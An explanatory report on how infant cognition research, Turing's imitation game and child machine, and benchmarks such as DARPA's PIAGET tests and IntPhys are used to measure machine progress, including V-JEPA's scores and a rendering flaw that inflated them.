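# Infant-level cognition, child-level language and conversation as measures of progress toward general intelligence

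## What infants and children can do, and Turing's two proposals

Researchers often measure progress in artificial intelligence by comparing machines with babies or older children. Some look at infant-level cognition, the expectations about objects, places and agents (people, animals and anything else that acts) that humans show in roughly their first 18 months, mostly without words. Others look at child-level language competence, the ability to understand and produce language as children of a stated age typically do. An older tradition, going back to the mathematician Alan Turing, judges a machine by how well it takes part in a conversation.

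People usually make these comparisons to judge how close machines are to general intelligence. The term has no agreed definition, but a workable one is the ability to handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people handle, including unfamiliar ones, rather than just one task such as chess. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be a machine with that ability at a human level, or in the wording of the Association for Psychological Science's *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, one "on a par with humans".

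This report often refers to three kinds of machine. A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next words, and writes by predicting repeatedly. A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. A video world model learns to predict missing or future parts of video, and does not have to handle words.

### A timeline of early development

The ages below are rough. Individual children differ by months, and in language often by more.

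| Typical age | What children do | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3½ to 5 months | Expect a hidden object to go on existing | Looking time |
| 6 months | Take a person's reach to be aimed at a particular object | Looking time |
| 6 months | Understand some common nouns | Looking at what a speaker names |
| 9 months | Search for a toy under a cloth | Reaching |
| About 12 months | Say first words | Speech |
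| 18 to 24 months | Put two words together ("more milk") | Speech |
| 2 to 3 years | Speak in short sentences | Speech |
| About 4 years | Pass verbal false-belief tests | Answering a question |

Infants understand words well before they can say them. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2023) cites a 2012 study by Bergelson and Swingley, which found that infants know the meanings of many common nouns at 6 months, about half a year before most of them say a recognisable word.

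In the verbal false-belief test in the last row, a child hears a story. For example, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. The experimenter asks where the boy will look for it. Most three-year-olds choose the drawer, where the chocolate really is. A child who says "the cupboard" has kept track of a belief of the boy's that the child knows is false. Gopnik and Wellman (2012), in *Reconstructing constructivism*, say children reach this understanding of the mind at about age 4.

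According to *Vicarious representation*, a paper on theories of social cognition, the proposed age for attributing mental states to others fell from four years to two, then to one and a half, and eventually to six and a half months, though all the recent proposals are disputed. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated a widely cited non-verbal test as closely as they could with 160 two-year-olds. Two of the original researchers took part. The study found no evidence that the children anticipated the actor's next move. It is safer to use age four, which is based on the verbal version.

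### Looking time and the drawbridge

A five-month-old cannot answer questions or follow instructions, so the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched what babies did when things disappeared. If an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth, a baby under about nine months old does not try to lift the cloth, even though the baby can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that the toy had stopped existing for the baby and was "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes".

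Another explanation is that getting the toy back takes two coordinated actions, one on the cloth and one on the toy, and infants only start to chain actions like this at about nine months. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, set out to test what infants know by requiring them only to look.

Their method relies on habituation, the decline in how long a baby looks at an event as it is repeated. Once looking time has dropped far enough, the experimenter shows something different. If the baby looks longer again, it has noticed the change. Violation of expectation is a more specific use of this method. Researchers compare how long a baby looks at a possible event and an impossible one, and count longer looking at the impossible one as surprise.

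Twenty-one infants, on average 5 months and 12 days old, sat on a parent's lap in front of a small stage. A wooden screen hinged to the floor swung through 180 degrees and back, like a drawbridge. Each trial ended when the baby looked away for two seconds or after two minutes. The trials continued until the baby's looking time over three consecutive trials fell to half or less of its level on the first three, which took about seven trials. Then a box appeared behind the screen. In both test events, the screen rose and hid the box. In the possible event, it stopped when it reached the box at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, it continued through the space where the box appeared to stand until it lay flat, then swung back to reveal the box intact. A one-way mirror and a second stage with an identical screen but no box created the illusion.

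The experiment is clever because a preference for novelty would produce the opposite result. The babies had already grown bored with the full swing, and the shorter swing was new, so a baby for whom the hidden box no longer existed should have looked longer at the possible event. Instead, the babies looked longer at the impossible event, on all three pairs of test trials and whichever event came first. If they had no real preference, a difference this large would turn up about four times in ten thousand (p = 0.0004). The two observers who timed the looks through peepholes could not see the stage, and the parents wore glasses that blocked their view, so the observers and parents are unlikely to have influenced the result.

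To check whether infants simply prefer a big swing to a small one, Baillargeon and colleagues showed another 22 infants the same two movements with the box off to one side, where neither movement was impossible. These infants had no overall preference (p = 0.42), though those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object stays where it was and that one solid object cannot pass through another. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, extended the finding to 4½-month-olds and some 3½-month-olds. However, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants*, attributed the infants' looking to preferences for novel and familiar displays.

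The adults who took part in *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* guessed that a set of basic abilities of this sort emerges at about two and a half years on average, but in published looking-time studies the average is around ten weeks.

Looking time can also show how babies interpret other people's actions. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, describe the standard procedure, which Amanda Woodward introduced in 1998. A baby watches a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, say a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then swap places, and the person reaches either for the ball, now on the left, or for the bear, now on the right. Six- and nine-month-olds look longer when the person reaches for the ball, as if they had understood the earlier reaches as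 aimed at the bear rather than at its location.

Three-month-olds look equally long at both. Woo and colleagues recorded 22.00 seconds for one and 22.02 for the other in a group of twenty. The bear had always stood in the same spot, so the person could have wanted either the bear or the spot, and the equal looking times don't show that babies this young see no goal at all. Three-month-olds learned that the toy was the goal when the person reached for the same toy in two different places, and that the place was the goal when she reached to one place whatever toy was there. They drew no such conclusion from passive movements.

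Ages found by measuring how long infants look do not carry over to other kinds of test. *Towards a Rational Constructivist Theory of Cognitive Development* (Xu, 2019) describes an experiment in which a ball drops behind a screen, towards a solid shelf that should stop it. Four-month-olds look longer if the ball turns up underneath the shelf. But two-and-a-half-year-olds who were asked to find the ball in a similar set-up searched below the barrier as often as above it. Each age in the table therefore depends on the kind of test as much as on the ability, and a child can fail one test of an ability years after looking times seemed to show it.

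### Where early knowledge comes from

One account of these findings is core knowledge, the hypothesis that humans have innate or very early systems for representing objects, agents, number and space. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, listed four systems and a possible fifth. Spelke now lists six, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. She places them between perception and belief because they run automatically and unconsciously, as vision does, but concern things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched or the intention behind an action. She holds that they work from birth, last for life and exist in many other animals. Part of the evidence comes from newborn babies and newly hatched chicks, which have had almost no time to learn.

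Core knowledge, if that is what infants have, has odd gaps. In an experiment that Xu ran with Susan Carey, a toy duck came out from behind a screen and went back, and then a ball did the same. An adult would infer that there were two objects behind the screen. When the screen came away to show only one, twelve-month-olds looked longer, but ten-month-olds did not.

The rival account is constructivism, on which children build their knowledge through experience. Piaget traced the idea of a permanent object through six stages, each growing out of what the baby could do. Gopnik and Wellman want to save this approach, but they concede that Piaget gave little detail about how the building works, and that later experiments overturned many of Piaget's empirical claims. They propose that children hold intuitive theories of the world and revise them much as scientists do, weighing hypotheses by Bayes'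 rule:

P(H | E) ∝ P(E | H) × P(H)

Here P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E, P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true, and P(H | E) is the probability of H after seeing E.

The three-month-olds show how this might work, and Woo and colleagues explain them in these terms. Suppose a baby starts out thinking "she wants the bear" and "she wants that spot" are equally likely. While the bear stays put, both hypotheses predict every reach, so the odds stay even and the baby has no reason to look longer at either test event. If the bear changes places and the hand follows it, the odds shift, because someone who cared only about places would reach the bear perhaps half the time. After four reaches to the bear, the odds in favour of "she wants the bear" are 16 to 1 (the numbers are only for illustration). An older baby who already expects people to reach for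 things rather than places favours the bear from the start.

Xu takes a position in between. Infants start with "proto-conceptual primitives", which are richer than sensations but not yet in a language-like format that could support learning a word such as "dog". Language, Bayesian learning and thinking things through then turn these primitives into adult theories.

Gopnik and Wellman allow that newborns may have innate theories, so the two camps are closer than their names suggest. The camps still disagree over what can change, since Gopnik and Wellman insist that experience can revise those theories even in infancy, whereas Spelke's core systems stay in place for life. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) raise a different objection to core knowledge, which is that if it is simply the product of evolution, nobody has explained how it develops in an individual baby. That seems fair, and looking times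 at four or five months cannot settle the question, because a baby of that age has already had months of watching things fall and people reach.

### The imitation game and the child machine

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up the question "Can machines think?" and thought it too vague to be worth discussing. The paper replaces it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator puts questions to both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead, the woman tries to help, and the answers come in typing so that voices give nothing away. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. (Turing had sketched a restricted form of the game in an earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*.)

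Typing keeps looks and voices out of the test, and questions can cover almost any field. Turing's sample dialogue includes a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is 105621, which is 100 too low, a mistake a human might make. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Machines have since taken many tests of this kind.

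Turing admitted that the game is biased against the machine. A machine might do something that counts as thinking but is very different from what people do, and it would then lose, so losing proves little about whether a machine can think. Turing thought this objection was strong, but not a concern if a machine did play the game well.

Turing's other proposal, towards the end of the paper, addresses how long the programming would take. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day, and worked out that sixty people at that rate might write a program able to play the game in fifty years, provided they threw nothing away. He suggested it might be quicker to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it into an adult one. In the paper, this reads more like a way of building a machine that could pass the first test than a test in itself, and Turing sets no standard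 for passing it. The Association for Psychological Science's column, however, treats it as a second, harder test.

Turing's plan depends on the child machine being simple. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that so little mechanism would be easy to program. If Spelke is right that infants are born with some knowledge, the child machine would take more programming than Turing hoped. Turing did allow for a more complex design. He also considered a child machine with a complete system of logic built in, and suggested trying different designs to see which learn best.

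Turing imagined teaching the machine with rewards and punishments, which make the behaviour just before them more or less likely to recur. These carry very little information, so the teacher would also need another channel, such as a symbolic language for giving orders. Turing thought the teaching could start with something abstract like chess, or with giving the machine the best available sense organs and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He recommended trying both.

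Turing tried to teach a simple child machine. Proudfoot's *Child machines* recounts that its program was incomplete, and that a "pain" signal cancelled tentative instructions while a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. It learned very slowly, and Turing called the result disappointing. Others picked up the idea. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger wrote a program for an early Cambridge computer that simulated a small child on a shopping errand and learned which shops stocked what. Much later, researchers built robots, including Rodney Brooks's Cog in the 1990s and Javier Movellan's robot toddler Diego-san, which learned to reach for objects and bring them to its mouth.

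## What "infant-level cognition" means when said of a machine

Turing wanted his child machine to learn roughly as a child learns. Someone who says that a machine has infant-level cognition may mean that it learns this way, but often means something much weaker. The phrase can mean that the machine responds as infants do on the same kind of test, that it generalises to new objects and scenes as well as infants do, or that it learned what it knows from roughly the experience a baby has to learn from.

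The claim about responses can be true of a program that has only memorised the test. Suppose a program stores every clip from a drawbridge experiment with the label "possible" or "impossible". It will sort those clips better than any baby, but if the experimenter paints the box a different colour, it will have no label for the new clip.

A model that learned from scenes like those in the test is harder to judge. Suppose it has watched ten thousand computer-made clips of balls rolling behind screens in a grey room, and the test uses new clips from the same room. It has not memorised the answers, but it does not have to generalise far. Babies have to generalise further. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* that babies come to the laboratory with plenty of experience of objects, but none of it from the laboratory.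 A looking-time experiment therefore tests whether they can apply what they learned at home to an unfamiliar setting. They get a short warm-up, but in the drawbridge experiment it showed only the swinging screen, with no box in its way.

A model might handle every new scene experimenters can think of after watching a million hours of ordinary video. An 18-month-old has been awake for about 6,000 hours, so the model would have had more than 150 times as much to watch. This hardly matters to someone who wants a robot that can keep track of things behind the sofa, but it matters a lot to the dispute between core knowledge and constructivism, because learning something from a million hours of video does not show that a baby could learn it in five months. Counting hours is also a crude way to compare the two, because babies touch things and choose where to look and, if Spelke is right, evolution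 has given them a head start.

### From a longer look to knowledge

Any comparison also depends on what infants' looking times establish about infants. Getting from a longer look to a piece of knowledge takes four premises:

1. Babies really do look longer at the impossible event, and the difference is not a fluke.
2. They look longer because the event is impossible, and not because something in it is new, familiar or eye-catching.
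3. The longer look reflects surprise, meaning that the baby expected something else.
4. The expectation comes from general knowledge about objects or people, and not from some narrower habit.

Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, defend this inference, provided researchers run the right controls. They say their review is not neutral, and Baillargeon ran the original drawbridge experiment.

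Critics have mostly attacked the second premise. The drawbridge design rules out a preference for novelty, but not a preference for the familiar. Babies who have not finished taking something in tend to go back to it. In a 1982 study that Margoni and colleagues describe, 3½-month-olds preferred a familiar object after 10 seconds with it and a new one after 30. Perhaps the drawbridge babies were still studying the full swing. Baillargeon's 1987 results count against this. The 3½-month-olds who quickly tired of the swing looked longer at the impossible event, while those who never tired of it looked equally at both. If the babies had still been studying the swing, those who never tired of it should have been the ones who looked longer at the impossible event.

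In another experiment, 5½-month-old babies watched a tall or a short toy rabbit pass behind a screen with a window cut high in it. Neither rabbit appeared in the window, which was impossible only for the tall one, and the babies looked longer at the tall one. Critics suggested in 1997 that babies watch only the strip of screen level with the rabbit's face, which for the tall rabbit includes the window, a new feature. However, other babies who first saw two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen then looked equally at the two events. The window was still at the tall rabbit's face height, but these babies had an explanation for what they saw, since one rabbit could go in on the left and another come out on the right. This result is hard to explain using only what the babies could see during the test.

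Some experiments skip the warm-up, so the babies have no earlier display to get bored with or attached to. In a 1993 study, 4½-month-olds saw a gloved hand let go of a box either on a platform or in mid-air, and the box stayed where it was. They looked longer when the box was in mid-air, but not if the hand kept hold of it.

Each control rules out one rival explanation, and a critic can always propose another. Margoni and colleagues accept this, but reply that only a few of the rivals are believable accounts of how babies take in a scene. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, answers "Not anymore", arguing that the method needs too many questionable assumptions and that its findings are not conclusive.

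### What happens when researchers pool the studies

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) examined the dispute statistically in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. They collected 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months and measured two effects in each. The surprise effect was how much longer babies looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one. The novelty effect was how much longer they looked at the expected event, which was visually new but broke no rule, than at the last warm-up trial.

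The surprise effect was about 2.1 seconds and the novelty effect about 1.7, or 0.29 and 0.24 in units of the spread between babies. The difference between the two effects is small enough to be chance. The surprise effect went in the predicted direction in 62 of the 76 studies. Evidence that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished was mixed. Kunin and colleagues tried two corrections for this, which lowered the surprise effect to 0.17 or 0.23, still clearly above zero.

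Babies who got bored faster during the warm-up later looked longer than other babies at new sights, but not at impossible ones such as a floating ball. If babies were responding only to visual novelty, these babies should have looked longer at both. This is good evidence for the first premise and decent evidence for the second. It is much weaker evidence for the fourth, because a response that isn't driven by novelty can still rest on something narrower than a belief that objects persist. The results also cover only expectations about objects and single agents.

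*Stable individual differences in infants' responses to violations of intuitive physics* (2021) gives another reason to think the looking times are more than noise. The babies who responded most strongly to one impossible event at 11 months also responded most strongly to a quite different one at 17 months, and the strength of their response predicted how curious they were about explanations at age three.

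The large replications are less encouraging, though they are only indirect evidence about the method. ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment in many places. In *Infants’ social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), the network repeated a well-known study in which one character helps another up a hill and a third pushes it down. The helper was preferred by 49.34 per cent of the babies, about what chance would produce. But the babies chose by hand, so the result is evidence against an early preference for helpful characters and provides little evidence about looking times.

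The familiarity objection rests on the idea that babies prefer the familiar at first and then switch to the new. For the network's fifth project, the ManyBabies 5 Team planned a direct test of this idea in *ManyBabies 5*. The team described the causes of infants' visual preferences as "poorly understood", even after decades of experiments that depend on those preferences. Lancaster University's *ManyBabies 5* page dates its share of the work from May 2025 to August 2026.

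If babies are surprised, they should show other signs of surprise too. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, measured whether the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds widened at unexpected events in four areas of knowledge, and found no clear effect across the four. The study included only 21 babies, and a sample that small would often miss an effect of the size Kunin and colleagues found.

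### Which premises carry over to a machine

Reliability is much less of a problem with machines. Experimenters can show a model thousands of clips without it getting tired or fussy.

The link between the measurement and surprise changes more. Researchers have to find out whether a baby's longer look reflects surprise, but they decide what counts as surprise in a machine. Some use prediction error, the difference between what a model predicted would come next and what came. In the tests that Moore and colleagues built, the developers program their systems to signal when a scene looks implausible. Weihs and Kembhavi, in *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, describe treating a clip as surprising if it was unlike the videos a model had seen before. They used this method for InfLevel, a benchmark with "infant-level" in its full name.

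That last definition brings back the novelty objection, because it uses a single number for both novelty and impossibility, which psychologists work hard to separate. A model might register a floating pen as unlike its earlier videos because pens in those videos always fell, but it might equally be reacting to the lighting or an unusual hand. Only controls can distinguish these explanations, so the second and fourth premises need as much support for a machine as for a baby, and probably more, because a machine may have trained on the kind of scene in the test.

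Infant and machine tests are also scored differently. Margoni and colleagues say that looking times show only whether a group of babies has an expectation, and cannot show that one violation is twice as surprising as another. Machine tests give percentage scores. By a rough calculation from Kunin and colleagues' average effect, a baby would look longer at an impossible event than at a possible one only about six times in ten. A machine that sorted clips no better than that would look like a failure. So "infants succeed at this by five months" does not mean that infants would score 90 per cent, and a score of 70 per cent on such a test does not show that a machine is below infant level.

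### Competence and performance

Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it shows on a particular test. Psychologists routinely rely on this distinction because babies often fail to show abilities they have.

Margoni and colleagues describe a study in which 4½-month-old girls looked longer when an object seemed to roll through an obstacle, but boys of the same age did not. Boys' depth perception matures later, so they could not tell whether the obstacle stood in the object's path. With a clearer layout, boys and girls succeeded at 2½ months. In another study they describe, 15-month-olds noticed when someone pretended to fill one cup and then to drink from the other, but failed when the person used shoes instead of cups. They succeeded with shoes once they had seen the person pretend to drink from one.

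Margoni and colleagues similarly argue that young infants fail to find Piaget's hidden toy because they can keep a hidden object in mind or carry out a two-step action, but not both at once.

Machines can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Six-month-olds failed a computer-animated test until researchers added better depth cues, and a model that learned from films of real kitchens may have similar trouble with simple graphics. If the test puts its questions in words, the model also has to understand the question. It would be unfair to excuse babies on these grounds and not machines, but any such excuse needs checking. The researchers who blamed the shoes changed only the babies' familiarity with them, and the failure went away. Someone who thinks poor graphics are hiding a model's grasp of solidity can run the same kind of experiment by changing only the graphics.

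Babies can also pass a test without having the competence it is meant to measure, if they are responding only to low-level novelty. The risk of a false pass is greater for machines, which, unlike babies, may have seen the test videos in advance.

### DARPA's 18-month target

The most ambitious attempt to make infants the standard for machines came from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military. DARPA's *Teaching Machines Common Sense Reasoning* (2018) announced the Machine Common Sense programme and defined common sense as the ability to perceive, understand and judge things in ways that nearly everybody shares. David Gunning, who started the programme, thought machines' lack of common sense was perhaps the main barrier between narrow AI applications and more general ones.

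One half of the programme aimed to build a system that would read the web "like a research librarian" and answer questions that an average adult could answer. The other half aimed to build one that would learn from experience like a child. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), expected the models in this second half to have the cognitive capabilities of an 18-month-old after four years. It listed the six domains of core knowledge and picked out three: objects, places and agents.

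Evaluators would test each milestone at three levels. At the level of prediction, a model watches a video and gives a surprise signal that the evaluators can compare with infants' looking. At the level of experience learning, the video introduces a new object, agent or place, and the model has to learn its properties. At the level of problem solving, the model has to use what it knows to complete a task. DARPA set targets for the share of milestones on which a model should match human performance:

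| Year | Prediction | Experience learning | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | none | none |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | none |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% for objects, 50% for agents and places | 50% |

Even a team that met every target would have missed half of the problem-solving milestones, so the targets were lower than the phrase "18-month-old" suggests. DARPA also said that it would not use them as the main basis for funding decisions.

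In its call, DARPA asked for models that responded as infants do and, at the level of experience learning, had some of infants' ability to deal with new things. It did not require the models to have anything like an infant's experience or to acquire abilities in the order children do. Teams chose their own training data and could either build knowledge in or have a model learn everything from scratch.

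### The 24 cells of a continuity test

Moore and colleagues were on the team that built the tests, which they named PIAGET (Psychometric Intelligent Agent Graphical Environment and Testbed). They systematically varied a few features of each scene, as psychologists do in experiments, rather than making one long list of possible and impossible videos. Another team on the programme produced the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which is about other people's goals.

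Their test of spatiotemporal continuity concerns the expectation that an object travels along an unbroken path. It varies four things:

- **Movement:** the object crosses the screen at a fixed distance, crosses while coming closer or going further away, or flies in on an arc and lands.
- **Plausibility:** the object moves normally, or it vanishes partway and reappears further along, where it would have been by then.
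- **Hiding:** the room is empty, or it contains two screens that the object passes behind.
- **Familiarity:** the teams could train their systems on this object, or the system has never met it.

In the rooms with screens, each clip starts with the screens lifting to show that nothing is behind them. An object normally goes behind one screen, crosses the gap and goes behind the other, but in the implausible version it never appears in the gap.

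Three kinds of movement and two levels each of plausibility, hiding and familiarity make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, or cells. The team generated 50 versions of the full set with different walls, floors and other surface details, or 1,200 clips if each version has one clip per cell. Comparing two cells that differ in only one feature shows how that feature affects performance. If a system does well when a familiar cylinder slides across an empty room but badly when an unfamiliar one does, the unfamiliar object is the problem, not sliding or hiding.

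Moore and colleagues also limited the practice material they gave the teams. Their software for making training scenes produced only plausible scenes and left out some of the movements, shapes and sizes in the test, though teams could train on any other data they liked. These limits make the test harder to pass by learning a narrow set of scenes, so it partly measures generalisation as well as responses. The protection may not last, because the researchers have since put all the test scenes online, where developers of later models can train on them.

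In the latest evaluation that Moore and colleagues report, the systems on average handled plausible scenes better when nothing hid the object, and did better with straight movement than with arcs. Some systems handled new objects much better than others. All of them were more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than the reverse, which the team calls an implausibility bias. The team found the same bias in every test of object understanding it had run.

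An overall score can hide this completely, as some invented machines show:

| Invented machine | Implausible scenes correct | Plausible scenes correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything implausible | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards "implausible" | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Has no leaning | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The biased machine would wrongly flag almost half of all normal events, but someone who looked only at how well it spots violations would think it had nearly mastered continuity. A looking-time study would not reveal such a bias either, because researchers subtract the time a baby looks at the possible event from the time it looks at the impossible one, which cancels out a general tendency to stare. To estimate how biased a system is, Moore and colleagues included trials in which very little happens and counted how often the system still called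 the scene plausible.

They do not explain the source of the bias, but the cells in a sample result they print give a hint. The system did very well on implausible scenes. On plausible ones it did worse with new objects than with familiar ones, and worst of all with objects on an arc, where it got fewer than a quarter right in some cells. A system that mistook the unfamiliar for the impossible would produce roughly this pattern. Critics of looking-time studies made the same argument about babies, and the remedy is similar. *Infant cognition* (2009) recommended factorial designs for infant research because they separate an event's plausibility from its novelty.

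Separate cells can also show whether a machine makes the same mistakes as infants. The team's test of object permanence includes objects that vanish and others that appear from nowhere. Adults are better at noticing appearances, while infants are better at noticing disappearances. A machine could have an infant's overall score but an adult's pattern of errors, which would make it a rather weak match for infants.

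DARPA (2022) reported progress mainly with robots. A two-legged robot called Cassie learned in simulation to carry shifting loads, and then walked on a treadmill for several minutes with loads that had previously made it fall immediately. A robot hand picked up more than 93 per cent of objects it had not met before, compared with 78 per cent for existing methods. These are useful skills, but the results do not measure what percentage of an 18-month-old's milestones the programme reached. *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, a later talk by Moore, is described in its title as a "post-mortem evaluation" of the programme. According to the abstract, the talk discusses the weaknesses in current AI that the programme exposed, but the abstract gives no score against the 18-month target.

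## Testing what machines expect of objects

The standard test of what a video model expects of objects copies the drawbridge experiment. Researchers show the model a possible clip and a matching impossible one, and measure its prediction error instead of looking time.

### How the surprise score works

Most of the results below come from V-JEPA, a family of video world models built at Meta. One network, the encoder, turns each small patch of video into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, predicts the representations of missing patches rather than their pixels. Training uses ordinary videos with no labels for objects. It blanks out large blocks of each video and adjusts both networks until the predictions come close. This pushes the encoder to keep predictable information, such as where a ball is heading, and to drop unpredictable details, such as the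 flicker of leaves.

The test itself has five steps:

1. The model gets the first few frames of a clip and predicts the representations of the next ones.
2. An encoder works out the representations of the frames that actually come next.
3. The prediction error is the average difference between the two.
4. The researchers repeat this all along the clip and average the errors, which gives one number, E.
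5. They do the same for the matched clip and subtract.

The surprise score is then:

S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

If S is above zero, the model has passed on that pair. A model that guessed would pass on half of them.

Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen drops. For simplicity, suppose three numbers represent what is behind the screen, and the model predicts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. In the possible clip, the ball is there and the representation is 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0, so E is 0.1. In the impossible clip, the ball is gone and the representation is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. The differences are 0.5, 0.7 and 0, so E is 0.4 and S is 0.3.

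A model's prediction error can be only slightly higher on impossible clips than on possible ones. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA on object permanence and found an average error of about 0.57 on impossible clips and 0.56 on possible ones. The average difference within a pair was 0.0078, a little over 1 per cent of the error. Errors on the possible clips differed from one another by about twice that much, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. An ordinary busy scene can easily produce a larger error than a plain scene in which a ball vanishes, so comparing errors works best when the two clips match in everything except the impossible event.

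### Why the clips come in fours

A model can get even perfectly matched pairs right for the wrong reason. If a test consists entirely of cubes that vanish behind a screen, a model that predicts empty stages poorly, for whatever reason, would get every pair right without representing that cubes continue to exist.

IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-made scenes, deals with this by using sets of four clips. For object permanence, a set looks like this:

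| | Cube there when the screen falls | No cube when the screen falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Cube there at the start** | Possible | Impossible |
| **No cube at the start** | Impossible | Possible |

Each beginning and each ending appears in one possible clip and one impossible clip, so no single frame can show whether a clip is possible. The model that rates empty stages as implausible gets the first row right and the second row wrong, so it scores 50 per cent. To score higher, a model has to connect the end of the clip with the beginning.

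Scores on these sets are not always comparable. Most researchers score pairs of clips, but *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) counts a set as correct only if both possible clips are rated more plausible than both impossible ones. Four clips can be ranked in 24 orders, and only four of those orders meet that standard, so guessing scores about 17 per cent instead of 50.

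### V-JEPA's 98 per cent

Earlier models that did well on such tests dealt in objects from the start. ADEPT (2019) combined rough representations of objects with a program that reasoned about their likely motion. PLATO (2022) learned its physical expectations from video, but its design made it represent a scene as a collection of objects. Garrido and colleagues wanted to know whether a general-purpose model could manage without this help. They tested V-JEPA on three benchmarks, none of which it had trained on:

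| Benchmark | Clips | Properties tested | V-JEPA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Computer-made, varied scenes | 3 | 98% |
| GRASP | Computer-made, uniform scenes | 10 | 66% |
| InfLevel-lab | Films of real objects | 3 | 62% |

The researchers also tested 20 untrained networks, with the same design but random settings, to find out how well a network could score on the clips without having learned anything. On GRASP's clips about support (whether an object stays up when nothing is under it), the untrained networks averaged 58 per cent. A smaller version of V-JEPA averaged 98 per cent on the same clips, so little of its success there comes from cues that an untrained network can also use. V-JEPA was the only model to beat the untrained networks clearly on all three benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two vision-language models of the time did little better than chance.

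The smaller V-JEPA beat the untrained networks on object permanence in every benchmark, but not on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suspect its training videos contain too few collisions. V-JEPA is also limited by its short memory. It processes three or four seconds of video at a time, but InfLevel's clips about solidity and gravity make sense only to a viewer who has seen an earlier event that introduces the objects.

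For each property, the researchers chose the number of frames a model received before predicting that gave the best score. This gave the models an advantage because, as the researchers point out, nobody tells a baby which property an experiment is about. When the number was the same for every property, V-JEPA's scores fell slightly but stayed above chance.

Garrido and colleagues concluded that a machine does not need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics. As evidence, they reported that a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video got more than 70 per cent of IntPhys pairs right on every property. A baby has far more than 128 hours of visual experience, but the model went over its videos roughly 2,000 times. Their claim is about what a machine can learn, so the model's success after training on instructional videos such as cooking tutorials does not bear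 on Spelke's evidence from newly hatched chicks.

### The splice in IntPhys

The 98 per cent score is now much less convincing. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the IntPhys clips. One of the team, Emmanuel Dupoux, helped to create IntPhys and worked on the V-JEPA study.

The flaw comes from the way the sets of four are made. IntPhys produces each impossible clip by joining the beginning of one possible clip to the end of the other. The computer rendered the two possible clips separately, and each has its own faint graininess, a difference of one or two levels of grey out of 255, so the grain changes at the join. In some clips this happens seconds before the screen falls, when nothing impossible is visible yet.

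Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a simple detector to test how well this cue identifies the impossible clip in a pair. It finds the frame at which the two clips first differ, checks which clip's background changes more there, and labels that clip impossible. The detector does not model objects or motion, yet it classifies 99.8 per cent of the 6,480 pairs correctly.

The team then repaired the clips by copying over any pixel that was nearly the same in both, which leaves the event as the only difference. They retested several models, including AVJ-WM, a world model of their own:

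| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (the "huge" version) | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (the largest version) | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% |

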